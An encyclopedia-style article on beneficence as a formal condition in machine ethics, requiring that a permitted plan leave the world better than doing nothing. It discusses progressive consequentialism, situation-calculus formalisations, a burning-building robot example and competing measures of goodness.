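# Beneficence as a condition on plans: requiring that an acceptable plan leave the world better

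## What the requirement says and where it comes from

As the term is used here, a moral rule for choosing plans satisfies beneficence if every plan it permits leaves the world better than doing nothing would. The condition belongs to machine ethics, which tries to build moral rules into automated decision-makers. The closest view in philosophy is the one Jamieson and Elliot (2009) defend in *Progressive Consequentialism*, that a right action is one whose consequences improve the world.

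*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses a burning office building as its running example. A robot can lead the employees out, set off the alarm and call the fire department, or go straight to the fire and put it out. Suppose that ten people work there and that two of them would get out unhurt if the robot did nothing. If the robot leads them out, all ten are unhurt. If it sets off the alarm and calls the fire department, six are unhurt. If it fights the fire first, it saves the building, but eight people breathe smoke in the meantime, so only two are unhurt. If only the number of unhurt people matters, the first two plans improve on doing nothing and the third does not. A rule that satisfies Beneficence therefore cannot permit fighting the fire first. It may permit the other two plans, but Beneficence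 alone does not require it to.

A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions that an agent could carry out from a given starting situation, and the *menu*, written Π, is the set of plans available in one choice. The *goodness* of a plan π, written g(π), is a number for how good the world is if the agent carries out π. In the fire example, g is a head count, but Beneficence does not specify what g measures. The *null plan*, ∅, contains no actions and represents doing nothing. A *permissibility function*, EP, takes a menu and returns the plans in it that the agent may carry out, possibly none.

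The *baseline* is the state of the world we compare a plan's result with. In the fire, it is the world in which the robot stands still and the fire runs its course. If the baseline were instead the moment before the robot moved, when nobody was hurt yet, even leading everyone out would not count as an improvement.

EP satisfies Beneficence when every plan it returns has more goodness than the baseline. The comparison is strict, so a plan exactly as good as the baseline fails, as fighting the fire first does at two against two. The condition covers every menu EP might face. A single menu where EP permits a plan no better than the baseline therefore shows that EP lacks Beneficence, but good verdicts in any number of examples do not prove that EP has it.

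### Necessary, sufficient, or both

The claim that the right thing to do is to make the world better can mean several things. Under Beneficence, a plan is permissible only if it improves the world. A rule can satisfy this condition and still forbid a plan that improves the world, perhaps because the plan breaks a promise or because a far better plan would have required no greater sacrifice.

A separate claim is that improvement is *sufficient* for a plan to be acceptable. A rule based on this claim must permit both the alarm and the evacuation. It could also permit fighting the fire first, because the claim doesn't cover plans that bring no improvement. Together, the two claims give the *improvement rule*, which permits all and only the plans that are better than the baseline. Limarga and colleagues call this rule "Hedonism", which is an unfortunate label because most philosophers use the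 word for the doctrine that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, and the improvement rule assumes nothing about what is good.

The distinction determines which objections apply to which view. If a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others, and g counts survivors, the plan improves on doing nothing, so the improvement rule permits it. Anyone who finds that monstrous has a reason to deny that improvement is sufficient, but can still accept Beneficence. If it is sometimes acceptable to do something that makes the world no better, however, then improvement isn't necessary, and Beneficence and the improvement rule are both false.

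Two better-known principles also sort plans by their results. *Maximising* permits only the best available plan, or any of several that tie for best. As the entry *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, classic utilitarianism is maximising in this way, and looks for the greatest total of good minus bad. *Satisficing* permits any plan whose results are good enough, and so needs a threshold. Applied to the fire, the rules give these verdicts:

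| Rule | Lead people out (10 unhurt) | Sound the alarm (6) | Fight the fire first (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement rule | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Maximising | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Satisficing, at least 8 unhurt | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Satisficing, at least 2 unhurt | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Maximising is stricter than the improvement rule in many cases, as the table suggests, but not in all. Suppose doing nothing would leave two people unhurt, and the robot's only available plans would leave one or none unhurt. Maximising over those plans permits the one that leaves one person unhurt, although it makes things worse than doing nothing. For this reason Limarga and colleagues list utilitarianism among the principles that lack Beneficence. Satisficing can also permit a plan that makes things worse. With a threshold of eight, it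 permits a plan that leaves eight people unhurt even where nine would have been unhurt if the robot had done nothing. Both rules allow this because maximising compares a plan only with the other available plans, and satisficing only with a fixed threshold, rather than with the baseline of doing nothing.

### The older duty of beneficence

This requirement is easy to confuse with a much older principle of the same name. *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a principle of beneficence as a moral obligation to act for the benefit of others, often by preventing or removing harm. Most moral theories have room for such a principle. Kant thought that everyone has a duty to help others according to their own means, but that the limits of this duty can't be fixed in the abstract. In Bernard Gert's theory, by contrast, the moral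 rules forbid causing harm, while helping people is an admirable ideal, required only in special roles such as a doctor's.

Philosophers who accept the duty of beneficence argue mostly about its limits. In one influential version, a person must help when someone else is at risk of a serious loss, the help is necessary and likely to work, and helping poses no significant risk or burden to the helper. In Peter Singer's much more demanding version, people in rich countries must prevent bad things whenever they can without giving up anything of comparable importance.

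A person can fulfil a duty to help others with a plan that Beneficence rules out. A nurse who leaves a ward unattended to drive a stranger to the airport acts for another's benefit, but probably lowers overall goodness. A plan can also satisfy Beneficence without helping anyone else. Spending the evening playing the cello alone may well improve on the baseline, because goodness includes the player's own enjoyment. Beneficence also applies to each plan separately. On most accounts of the duty to help, a person who gave generously on Monday may idle on Tuesday, but Beneficence requires Tuesday's plan to bring an improvement of its own.

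Beneficence only rules plans out, so it does not by itself require anyone to help. A permissibility function that returned no plans from any menu would satisfy it. A reader can therefore accept a duty to help others, as most people do, without accepting Beneficence, which needs a separate argument.

### From a complaint about utilitarianism to a formula

Philosophers' argument for the requirement begins with the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism describes a person with serviceable but dirty shoes who wants a new pair for $100. The same money, given to the right charity, would save a life. A requirement to maximise the good would make it wrong to buy the shoes and, by the same reasoning, to watch television on almost any evening. Many people think that giving the money away would be better but that keeping it is not wrong.

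Robert Elliot, an Australian philosopher, seems to have been the first to answer the complaint by requiring improvement instead of the best outcome. He and Dale Jamieson trace the idea to a few pages of Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1998, though they cite it as 1997). The book is about environmental restoration, and in particular whether land restored after ecological damage is worth less than it was before the damage. Elliot and Jamieson developed the idea in a 1997 talk in New Orleans and published the full paper in 2009.

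Jamieson and Elliot say that any consequentialist theory needs an account of what makes consequences good, a principle fixing how much good an action must do to be right, and a decision about what the principle applies to (single acts, rules, whole lives). They think the trouble lies in the principle. Satisficing changes it too, but they find its threshold arbitrary. If a right action must achieve 20 per cent of the best possible result, why not 19.9 or 20.1? They add that Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as a rule of thumb for people who lack the time and information to find the best option, and that a good rule of thumb need not be a good account of what makes actions right. They argue that requiring improvement is as natural a threshold as requiring the best result, and less demanding.

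Jamieson and Elliot distinguish three complaints about utilitarianism's demands: that they are too large, that they never let up, and that they alienate people from their own projects and from those close to them. The improvement standard deals well with the first, since someone who buys shoes does nothing wrong if this makes the world even slightly better than leaving the money in a drawer. It does less about the second, because every permitted act must still improve something, and Jamieson and Elliot write that the struggle for improvement "should be constant". They concede that our obligations may remain very strenuous by the standards of common sense.

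They first state the view as the improvement rule, under which an action is right, stipulated to mean permissible, if it improves the world. They later add an efficiency condition, which requires an agent to get the best result available for a given effort, so improving the world is no longer sufficient for an action to be right. The resulting view is close to Beneficence with an extra requirement.

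Joe Slater, in *Ergo*, treats Jamieson and Elliot's principle as another account of what is good enough, and so as a form of satisficing. Formally that seems right, since the improvement rule has a threshold just above the baseline. Jamieson and Elliot can reply that they didn't have to choose a percentage, though they did have to choose a baseline from the several they consider, so some of the arbitrariness may have moved from the percentage to the baseline. The classification matters because Bradley shows, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), that every version of satisficing he formulates allows an agent to bring about a lesser good in order to prevent a greater one. In the abstract of an undated talk, *Improving Progressive Consequentialism*, Jamieson takes up the general worry that the view now demands too little, and promises a version that avoids it.

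Jamieson and Elliot also claim John Stuart Mill as a precursor of the idea. They quote his remark in *On Liberty* that utility must rest on the interests of man "as a progressive being". They also quote a passage from his book on Auguste Comte, where he says that duty extends further as society improves, because virtues that were once rare become common and people come to expect them. This second passage fits their thought that standards rise as the world gets better. It is weaker support for the principle itself, because Mill ties duty there to what has become common conduct and does not compare the world after an act with the world without it. Jamieson and Elliot say they do not want to get into Mill scholarship.

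Jeremy Bentham looks like a better candidate. He wrote that an act conforms to utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to diminish it. Several commentators, including Anthony Quinton, have taken him to mean that an act is right if it produces more pleasure than pain. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, argues that they misread him, and that Bentham compares each act with not doing it. Suppose an act yields two units of pleasure and one of pain, while not doing it yields three of pleasure and no pain. On Quinton's reading the act is right, although the people affected, taken together, would be better off without it.

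*Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) defends this as a view in its own right: an act is right if and only if its outcome is no worse than that of not doing it. Its resemblance to the improvement rule is mostly superficial. Gustafsson's view allows ties, and not doing a particular act is seldom the same as doing nothing, since a person who puts down one philosophy paper will probably pick up another. Gustafsson also argues that avoiding all wrongdoing on Bentham's view requires following the best available course of action, so the view does not help anyone who finds maximising too demanding.

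The first book-length treatment is Mark Vorobej's *Progressive Consequentialism* (2024). Vorobej uses the term "progressive constraint" for the claim that morality obliges each of us to leave the world "in better shape" than we found it. According to the publisher's description, this injunction is profoundly ambiguous, and the book tries to separate its meanings and test the most promising ones. The chapters include discussions of a version of the view concerned with character, the pond argument (Singer's case of a child drowning in shallow water), and charitable giving.

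"Leave the world better than you found it" is ambiguous. It sounds like a standard for a whole life, which a doctor who saves hundreds of patients but is habitually rude to waiters could meet. Beneficence applies to each plan separately, so each rude remark that does no good fails, whatever the doctor did at the hospital. The slogan also compares the world with how it was when we arrived, while the encyclopedia's summary of progressive consequentialism compares it with how it would be if we did nothing.

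Limarga and colleagues reached the formal condition differently, while looking for a way to check whether a computer scientist's version of an ethical principle captures what it should. They listed fifteen properties that such a principle might have, including beneficence, and proved which of these properties each of five principles has. They cite Geoffrey Scarre's textbook *Utilitarianism* for the philosophical basis of beneficence, and do not cite Jamieson or Elliot.

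## Writing the condition down for a planner

An automated planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. To apply Beneficence, it needs a description of the world from which it can compute what each action would change. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga and colleagues write this description in the *situation calculus*, a logical language for reasoning about action, which dates back to John McCarthy in 1958. They use a later version by Raymond Reiter. They chose the language because it is well established and easy to translate into similar languages.

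### From a plan to a number

A *fluent* is a fact that can change, such as whether the building is on fire or a particular employee is injured. A *situation* is a history consisting of the starting situation, s0, and every action since. We write do(a, s) for theситuation that results from performing action a in situation s. If the robot evacuates the building and then calls the fire department, the new situation is do(call, do(evac, s0)). For a whole plan π, this is shortened to do(π, s0).

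The modeller writes a precondition for each action, stating when the action is possible, and a rule for each fluent, stating when it will be true after an action. A fluent is true afterwards if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. For the fire, one rule that fits the published verdicts is that an employee is injured after an action if he was already injured, or if he was still inside and the action was not evacuation. A program can apply such rules one action at a time to work out which facts hold at the end of a plan.

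The *state* of a situation is the set of fluents true in it. Switching a lamp on and off again produces a new situation, because the history is longer, but the room is back in its old state. Goodness is a property of states, so goodness(π), or g(π), is the score of the state in which π ends. Harm done during the plan therefore affects the score only if it changes the final state. If the robot knocks someone over and the bruise has healed by the end of the plan, the plan scores the same as one in which the robot walked around them.

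Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, also score plans by their final states, because a good plan may need a step that makes things worse for a while, and a rule that judged each step alone would forbid it. They leave temporary harms to the modeller, who can add a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

The null plan contains no actions, so do(∅, s0) is s0, and goodness(∅) is the goodness of the starting state. Limarga and colleagues likewise require overall goodness to be higher at the end of the plan than at the beginning. In their model only actions change the state, so doing nothing leaves the starting state as it was, though in a real fire the situation soon changes even if no one acts.

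### The formula and the principles it separates

Here the menu Π contains only plans that the agent can execute and that reach a goal. Limarga and colleagues assume that the goal is ethically acceptable. The ethical check begins after the usual planning is finished. The permissibility function EP takes the starting situation as a second input and, unlike most planning methods, may return no plan.

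Beneficence then takes one line:

If π ∈ EP(Π, s0), then goodness(π) > goodness(∅).

Because the comparison is strict, the null plan itself can never get through.

Checking a single plan for beneficence requires simulating it and comparing the scores of its first and last states, without searching through alternatives. Checking a plan against utilitarianism is much harder, because some unconsidered plan may lead to a better state. Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete in their planning language, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

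Limarga and colleagues define five ethical principles, each as a version of EP. Two of them use the goodness score. For the other three, the modeller marks certain facts as harmful, without specifying degrees of harm.

- Utilitarianism permits the plans with the most goodness in the menu.
- "Hedonism" permits every plan with more goodness than the null plan.
- No New Harm permits a plan if it ends with no harm that was absent at the start.
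- Remove Harm permits a plan if it ends with none of the harms that were present at the start.
- Harm Avoidance permits a plan if it ends with no harm at all.

The harm principles all make an exception for unavoidable harms, which are those that would be present at the end of every plan in the menu. "Hedonism" here refers to the improvement rule, not the doctrine about pleasure.

Limarga and colleagues then ask which of eight ethical properties each principle has. (The other seven of their fifteen properties come from social choice theory, which studies voting rules and other ways of choosing.)

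| Property | What it requires | Which principles have it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential Equivalence | Plans that end in the same state get the same verdict | All five |
| Maximal Welfare | No plan in the menu has more goodness than a permitted one | Utilitarianism |
| Aggregationism | Any plan at least as good as a permitted plan is also permissible | Utilitarianism, "Hedonism" |
| Independence | A plan permitted in one menu is permissible in every menu that contains it | "Hedonism" |
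| Beneficence | Every permitted plan has more goodness than the null plan | "Hedonism" |
| Positive Responsibility | Plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | No New Harm |
| Negative Responsibility | Plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | Remove Harm |
| Harmlessness | If a plan is permissible, so is any plan that ends with the same harms or fewer of them | No New Harm, Remove Harm, Harm Avoidance |

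Some of the names suggest more than the formulas contain. The formula for Aggregationism never mentions people, although its name sounds like it is about adding up their welfare. It would hold just as well if goodness measured the condition of the building. Harm Avoidance combines two principles that have one responsibility property each, yet it has neither property, which Limarga and colleagues themselves find counter-intuitive. It lacks both because its verdict depends on old and new facts together, so two plans that agree only on the new facts, or only on the old ones, can get different verdicts.

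Limarga and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for writing down ethical principles by intuition, and propose that a principle is well defined if and only if it satisfies all of its distinguishing properties. For "Hedonism" these are Independence and Beneficence. But Beneficence is a weak check on this rule, because the rule's definition and the property contain the same inequality. If that inequality compared the plan with the wrong thing, the mistake would be in both, and the rule would still pass.

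### The burning building as published

The published version of the fire example gives no head counts. At the start the building is on fire and all the employees are inside. The robot's actions are evac, call and extg (extinguishing the fire), and a plan can combine them in different orders. The employees will get injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows for as long as the fire burns. Limarga and colleagues apply utilitarianism and the improvement rule under three measures of goodness:

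| Measure of goodness | Plans utilitarianism permits | Plans the improvement rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uninjured employees | [evac], [evac, call], [evac, call, extg], [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call] | none |
| A penalty for injuries and a reward for extinguishing the fire | [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call], [extg, evac], [extg, evac, call] | none |
| Safety first, then the building | [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call] | none |

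The first empty result follows from using the start as the baseline. Nobody is hurt at the start, so no plan can raise the number of unhurt people, and even a plan that begins with evacuation only keeps it the same. The rule therefore forbids the robot from leading everyone out of a burning building.

This menu also explains four of the Beneficence verdicts in the table of properties. Utilitarianism permits [evac], and so do all three harm principles when the only harm is injury to employees. Since [evac] only equals the baseline, none of the four has Beneficence.

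Limarga and colleagues give no reason in the text for the other two empty results. The one for the second measure is surprising because the plan [evac, extg] ends with everyone unhurt and the fire out. It should earn the reward and no penalty, while the starting state, with the fire still burning, earns neither. But [evac, call, extg] ends the same way, and utilitarianism forbids it under this measure, so the score probably includes a further penalty for the time the fire burns. If that penalty is large enough, even a quick rescue could score below the starting state, when the building had suffered little damage. This is a guess without the numbers.

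The third measure uses a principle first to select plans by safety, and then to choose among the remaining plans by the state of the building. If the improvement rule is used this way, it rejects every plan in the first stage and leaves none for the second.

A rule that permits no plan isn't necessarily mistaken. Harm Avoidance also permits none in this example when injuries and the fire count equally as harms. No New Harm then permits only plans that begin with evacuation, Remove Harm permits only plans that begin with extinguishing the fire, and no plan begins with both. Limarga and colleagues suggest that an ethical dilemma may be a situation in which no plan is acceptable. But that doesn't justify the improvement rule's result under the first measure, which counts only safety. Evacuation keeps everyone safe, so the robot has a good option, but the rule rejects it because of the baseline.

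### Other tests of net benefit

Limarga and colleagues introduce "Hedonism" by way of an earlier system. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) programmed a "Principle of Benefits Vs. Costs", which permits an action only if its good consequences outweigh its bad ones. Their program scores each consequence by multiplying together the number of people affected, the weight of the group they belong to, and the weight of the value or right at stake. It adds up the scores of the good consequences, subtracts those of the bad, and forbids the action if the total is below zero. The code therefore permits an action whose good and bad consequences score equally, although the principle as worded forbids it.

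The program also never scores the option of doing nothing, and whether this matters depends on the measure of goodness. In an example from Berreby and colleagues, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease. Out of a hundred patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. If a cure counts as good and a death as bad, the totals are −5, 5 and 20, so the test forbids Alpha and permits the other two. An untreated patient counts as zero on this scale, so comparing each treatment with zero is the same as comparing it with no treatment.

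Berreby and colleagues then change the measure to respect for the right to life. Any event that involves people without violating this right now counts as good, including a treatment having no effect. The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged therefore count in its favour, its total becomes 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, and the test permits all three treatments. But if the doctor gave no treatment and the disease killed nobody in the meantime, all hundred patients would keep their lives, for a score of 100 on the same scale. Alpha therefore passes the test of benefits against costs but fails Beneficence, because it scores 40 points less than giving no treatment.

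Lindner and colleagues include a test of net benefit in their version of the doctrine of double effect, a traditional account of when someone may do something that has both good and bad effects. They permit a plan if it meets five conditions:

1. None of its actions is bad in itself.
2. The goal includes something good.
3. The goal includes nothing bad.
4. No harm serves as a means to the goal.
5. The final state has a utility above zero.

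The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in it. Like Beneficence, the fifth condition is strict, but it compares the plan with zero instead of with the empty plan.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Lindner and colleagues count each person as +1 if alive and −1 if dead, so pulling the lever gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4. Their planning language includes outside events, so the trolley moves even if nobody acts, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling the lever therefore passes whether its total is compared with zero or with the total for doing nothing.

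The two tests disagree when the background is different. Suppose the five people are standing well clear, the trolley is heading down an empty track, and the bystander diverts it into the one man anyway. The final state still scores 4, so the fifth condition holds. The other four also hold, since pulling a lever is neutral in itself, the goal is for the five to be alive, and the man's death is not a means to that goal. The formal doctrine therefore permits a pointless killing, because the five lives outweigh the man's death even though the five were never in danger. Beneficence rules out the killing because doing nothing would have scored 6.

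A threshold of zero can also be too strict. If an earlier, irreversible disaster adds −10 to every final state, pulling the lever in the original case ends at −6 and fails the condition, even though doing nothing would end at −14. Like the fixed thresholds of satisficing, zero may be impossible to reach in a bad world, even though it is easy to reach in a good one.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, start from an idea closer to Beneficence, that an agent acts to make the world more compatible with its values than it was before. Their system classifies each fact as acceptable or unacceptable by comparing it with thresholds that represent the agent's values. It then lets the agent use only actions that bring about acceptable facts, without computing a total.

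This filter can forbid an action that would improve things. If a broken window is unacceptable, the agent may not break one to rescue ten people. The filter can also allow an action that makes things worse, because the basic definition does not limit which facts an action may remove. An action that destroyed several things the agent valued and added one trivial acceptable fact would pass. Wyner and colleagues note that unacceptable facts can also persist from before the action. They offer a stricter definition that requires the agent to remove some of these facts, but it still does not protect the good ones.

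### Planning systems since 2025

Few researchers seem to have adopted the comparison with doing nothing so far. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey co-written by three of the 2024 paper's authors, describes two tests that balance benefits and harms. One is the test from 2017 that forbids actions with a negative total. The other is a Pareto test, which permits an action if no other action has more good consequences or fewer bad ones. Neither test takes into account what would happen if the agent did nothing.

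Three of the same researchers, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, have since built *Principles2Plan* (2025), a planning tool that treats "beneficence" as a general ethical principle, without a formula. A user supplies a planning problem and names one or more principles, and a language model proposes rules that fit the case. In a self-driving car, for example, a passenger's medical emergency may justify an unauthorised shortcut to the hospital, but a leisure trip does not justify a shortcut. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The program turns these ratings into costs for particular actions and passes them to a standard planner.

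Costs of this kind steer the planner away from bad plans, but they don't set a minimum standard that a plan must meet. A planner that searches for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal will return a plan even if every way of reaching it is worse than doing nothing. To enforce Beneficence, the designer would have to add a separate check on the resulting plan and a way for the system to decline the goal.

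*Formal Raising* (2026) replaces net benefit with a ranking. The method counts the ethical properties each candidate action violates at each priority level and, starting from the top, prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the candidates differ. If protecting life ranks above truthfulness, the method prefers a lie that saves a life to a truth that leads to a death, and the designer doesn't have to write an exception for such lies. The ranking resembles the measure in the fire example that puts safety before the building. It avoids having to decide how much damage is as bad as an injury, but it compares the candidates only with one another, so it considers doing nothing only if that is one of the candidates.

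All these comparisons become harder when a plan's outcome is uncertain. The 2024 formula assigns each plan a single final state, and Limarga and colleagues leave uncertainty to future work. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for planning under uncertainty that allows for several moral theories that may disagree. The method draws on the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it was defensible at the time. The paper's case study is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The plan might save a life or might fail, and a formula with one final state per plan cannot represent both possibilities.

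A designer could instead put expected goodness into the formula, meaning the average goodness of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That still leaves open whether to judge a plan by what the agent expected or by what happened. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) treat these as two versions of consequentialism and apply both to Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house, and tells his interrogators that Ramon is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be there, and the lie gets him killed. The lie was permissible judged by the outcome Pablo expected, but not by the actual outcome.

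A planner working from Pablo's beliefs would score a final state in which Ramon is alive. Someone using the formula to approve plans in advance has only that score, while someone investigating afterwards will know the score of the actual state. A rule used for both purposes should therefore state whether goodness(π) refers to the predicted state or the actual one.

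## Deciding what counts as a better world

The beneficence condition compares two numbers, and the designer of g decides what they measure. Two designers can accept the same formula and still disagree about most plans. For example, one may add up everyone's welfare while the other rejects any plan that leaves someone worse off, or one may look a week ahead and the other a century.

### Total gains and individual losses

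Suppose three people will each have a welfare level of 10 if the agent does nothing, and a plan would change these levels to 25, 10, and 4. The total rises from 30 to 39, so the plan improves the world if g is the total. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if at least one person gains and nobody loses. The plan fails that standard because the third person falls from 10 to 4.

Other measures give extra weight to people who are badly off, and they disagree about this plan too:

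| Measure of goodness | Doing nothing | The plan | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 30 | 39 | yes |
| Sum of square roots | 9.49 | 10.16 | yes |
| Product | 1,000 | 1,000 | no |
| Lowest level | 10 | 4 | no |

The product stays the same because the first person's welfare rises by a factor of 2.5 and the third person's falls by the same factor. Beneficence requires a strict improvement, so an unchanged product isn't enough.

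In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga and colleagues don't specify how to add up welfare. They say only that everyone agrees the welfare of two people is better than the welfare of one. Even that is too strong if g is an average. If three people have a total welfare of 30, adding a fourth with a welfare level of 1 would raise the total to 31 but lower the average from 10 to 7.75.

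They also say that Consequential Equivalence, the condition that plans with the same final state get the same verdict, implies impartiality, but it doesn't if impartiality means that everyone's welfare counts equally. The states (25, 10, 4) and (4, 10, 25) are different, so a measure that gave the first person's welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's could rank the first state far above the second without breaking the condition. A designer who wants everyone to count equally has to build that into g.

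A technical drawback of the Pareto standard is that no single score can express it. Neither (10, 10, 10) nor (25, 10, 4) is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the two would need equal scores. The same is true of (25, 10, 4) and (10, 10, 11). But then (10, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 11) would also have equal scores, although moving from the first to the second benefits someone and harms nobody. A program that uses this standard must therefore compare outcomes person by person.

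The Pareto standard would also forbid many plans that do a lot of good. A new clinic may help thousands of patients, but it would fail the standard if it made one street noisier. The standard forbids a surgeon from killing one patient to save five, but it also forbids a bystander from diverting the trolley. Counting survivors would permit both. Anyone who wants to forbid the surgeon's act and allow the bystander's needs something besides a measure of welfare, perhaps a duty that depends on who is acting.

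### The final state and the way there

Consequential Equivalence rules out any distinction between two treatments that leave a patient equally healthy, even if one of them involves a month of pain. To see how much this can matter, suppose a patient's welfare level is 6 every day without an operation. With the operation, it is 2 on the first two days, 6 on the third and 8 from then on.

| Last day counted | Level that day, with and without the operation | Total so far, with and without the operation |
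|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 12 |
| Day 4 | 8 and 6 | 18 and 24 |
| Day 7 | 8 and 6 | 42 and 42 |
| Day 8 | 8 and 6 | 50 and 48 |

The operation is an improvement from day 4 if only the final state counts. If the whole course counts, it is an improvement only from day 8, when the patient has more than made up for the bad days.

The *horizon*, the last moment that counts, affects the verdict on either measure. In the 2024 formula, the horizon is the end of the plan, because g scores the state after the last action. A plan that ends with the patient in bed on day 2 would fail, but the same plan with a week of waiting added could pass if the model includes recovery over time. g would also score plans of different lengths at different dates. It seems better to use one date for every plan and for the baseline.

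Jamieson and Elliot compare values of the world at a time they call T2, but they don't say how long after the action T2 should be. A short horizon makes the calculation easier, but it favours plans whose harms come later. Farmers who pump an aquifer dry may improve the world for ten years but leave it worse for the next fifty.

A designer who cares about suffering along the way can let g score the whole history of actions. The situation calculus allows this because a situation contains that history. Beneficence still makes sense with such a measure, since it only compares two numbers, but Consequential Equivalence no longer holds. Alternatively, the designer can keep scoring final states and add lasting facts to them, such as "the patient was in pain", as Lindner and colleagues suggest. This preserves Consequential Equivalence, but only by weakening it. If the designer recorded every step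 this way, no two different plans would end in the same state, and Consequential Equivalence would require nothing.

### Goods with no common measure

Using a single welfare level assumes that health, friendship and knowledge can be measured on one scale. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez denied that they can. Although he opposed consequentialism, Limarga and colleagues cite the same page of his *Against Consequentialism* (1978) for both the improvement rule and Independence, the condition that whether a plan is acceptable does not depend on the alternatives.

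*Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism*, an annotated list of Grisez's writings, traces the article to a manuscript whose central argument he had restated in a short paper, *Choice and Consequentialism* (1977). The short paper does not support Independence, because the consequentialist it describes tells people to adopt whichever proposal is expected to do more good than its alternatives. Whether a proposal is acceptable therefore depends on what else is available, which is closer to maximising than to the improvement rule.

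According to Grisez, people deliberate only when they feel drawn to incompatible options, none of which promises everything they want, and they choose an option for the sake of some good it offers. If all these goods had a common measure and one option offered more than another, he argues, any reason to choose the worse option would also be a reason to choose the better one, and there would be a further reason to choose the better one. Nobody could then knowingly choose the worse option, so nobody could deliberately do wrong, and it would be pointless to say that people ought to choose the greater good. Since people do face real choices, he concludes that "greater good" has no definite meaning until they have chosen.

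The weak step is the claim that every reason for choosing the worse option is also a reason for choosing the better one. A concert may be worth more to someone than a bottle of wine, but it doesn't provide the wine, and a person who craves the wine may knowingly give up the concert. People also care more about themselves than about strangers. Someone can agree that $100 would do more good at a charity and still spend it on shoes. Grisez explains such cases by claiming that morality and self-fulfilment are incommensurable, and he thinks a consequentialist can't say the same. But a consequentialist needs a common measure only for the good of the world, and can accept that people's motives follow a different measure.

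Grisez's conclusion may be true even if this argument for it fails, since it is hard to say how much health would make up for the loss of a friendship. He does allow one kind of comparison, where one option brings all the benefits of another and more, and other things are equal. The first option is then better in a practical, non-moral sense. This works like the Pareto standard, with goods in place of people.

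Suppose that a town has health and learning at (5, 5), and that we can at least measure each good separately. Three readings of the requirement then give different verdicts on possible results:

| Result (health, learning) | Must be better | Must not be worse | Must be better, with health first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | passes | passes | passes |
| (7, 3) | fails | passes | passes |
| (4, 9) | fails | passes | fails |
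| (5, 5) | fails | passes | fails |

If a single number measures how good the world is, a plan that doesn't make the world worse leaves it at least as good. Without a common measure for the two goods, (7, 3) is neither better than (5, 5), nor worse, nor equally good. Requiring only that each plan not make things worse is then risky over time. The town could go from (5, 5) to (7, 3) and then to (4, 4). Neither step would make things worse, but the town would end up with less of both goods.

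Putting health first avoids this problem, but it lets the smallest gain in health justify the loss of every school. It also requires someone to decide the order. In his later book *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez accepts that goods become comparable once a person adopts a ranking, but he thinks people create the ranking by choosing. If he is right, designers who put safety before property, as in the fire example, have made a commitment rather than discovered which outcome is better.

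Limarga and colleagues see the difficulty of ordering all states as a reason to consider principles about harm instead. Their Harmlessness condition compares two plans only when every harm in one is also in the other, so it doesn't require judging whether a burn is worse than a broken arm.

### Probable and expected improvement

A plan with a 90 per cent chance of improving the world by 1 and a 10 per cent chance of making it worse by 20 will probably improve the world, but its expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. Conversely, buying a smoke alarm will probably waste a little money, but the slight chance that the alarm saves a life can make the expected change positive.

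A rule that requires only probable improvement fails badly when an agent acts often. If a machine carried out the first plan a hundred times, with independent results, five failures would be enough to wipe out all the gains, and the chance of fewer than five is about 2 per cent. The hundred actions together would therefore almost certainly make the world worse, even though each one would probably improve it.

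Expected improvement avoids this result but requires more of g. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the scores matters, so a designer could replace every positive score with its square root without changing any verdict. An expected value also depends on how far apart the scores are. Someone who knows only that an injury is worse than a damaged building can apply the original formula but can't calculate an expected value.

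Jamieson and Elliot's efficiency condition also doesn't settle whether an agent should prefer a small, reliable improvement to a larger, doubtful one. They motivate the condition with a choice between a benefit of N and a benefit of N+1, where the agent can deliver either one with the same effort and certainty.

### Effects nobody can foresee

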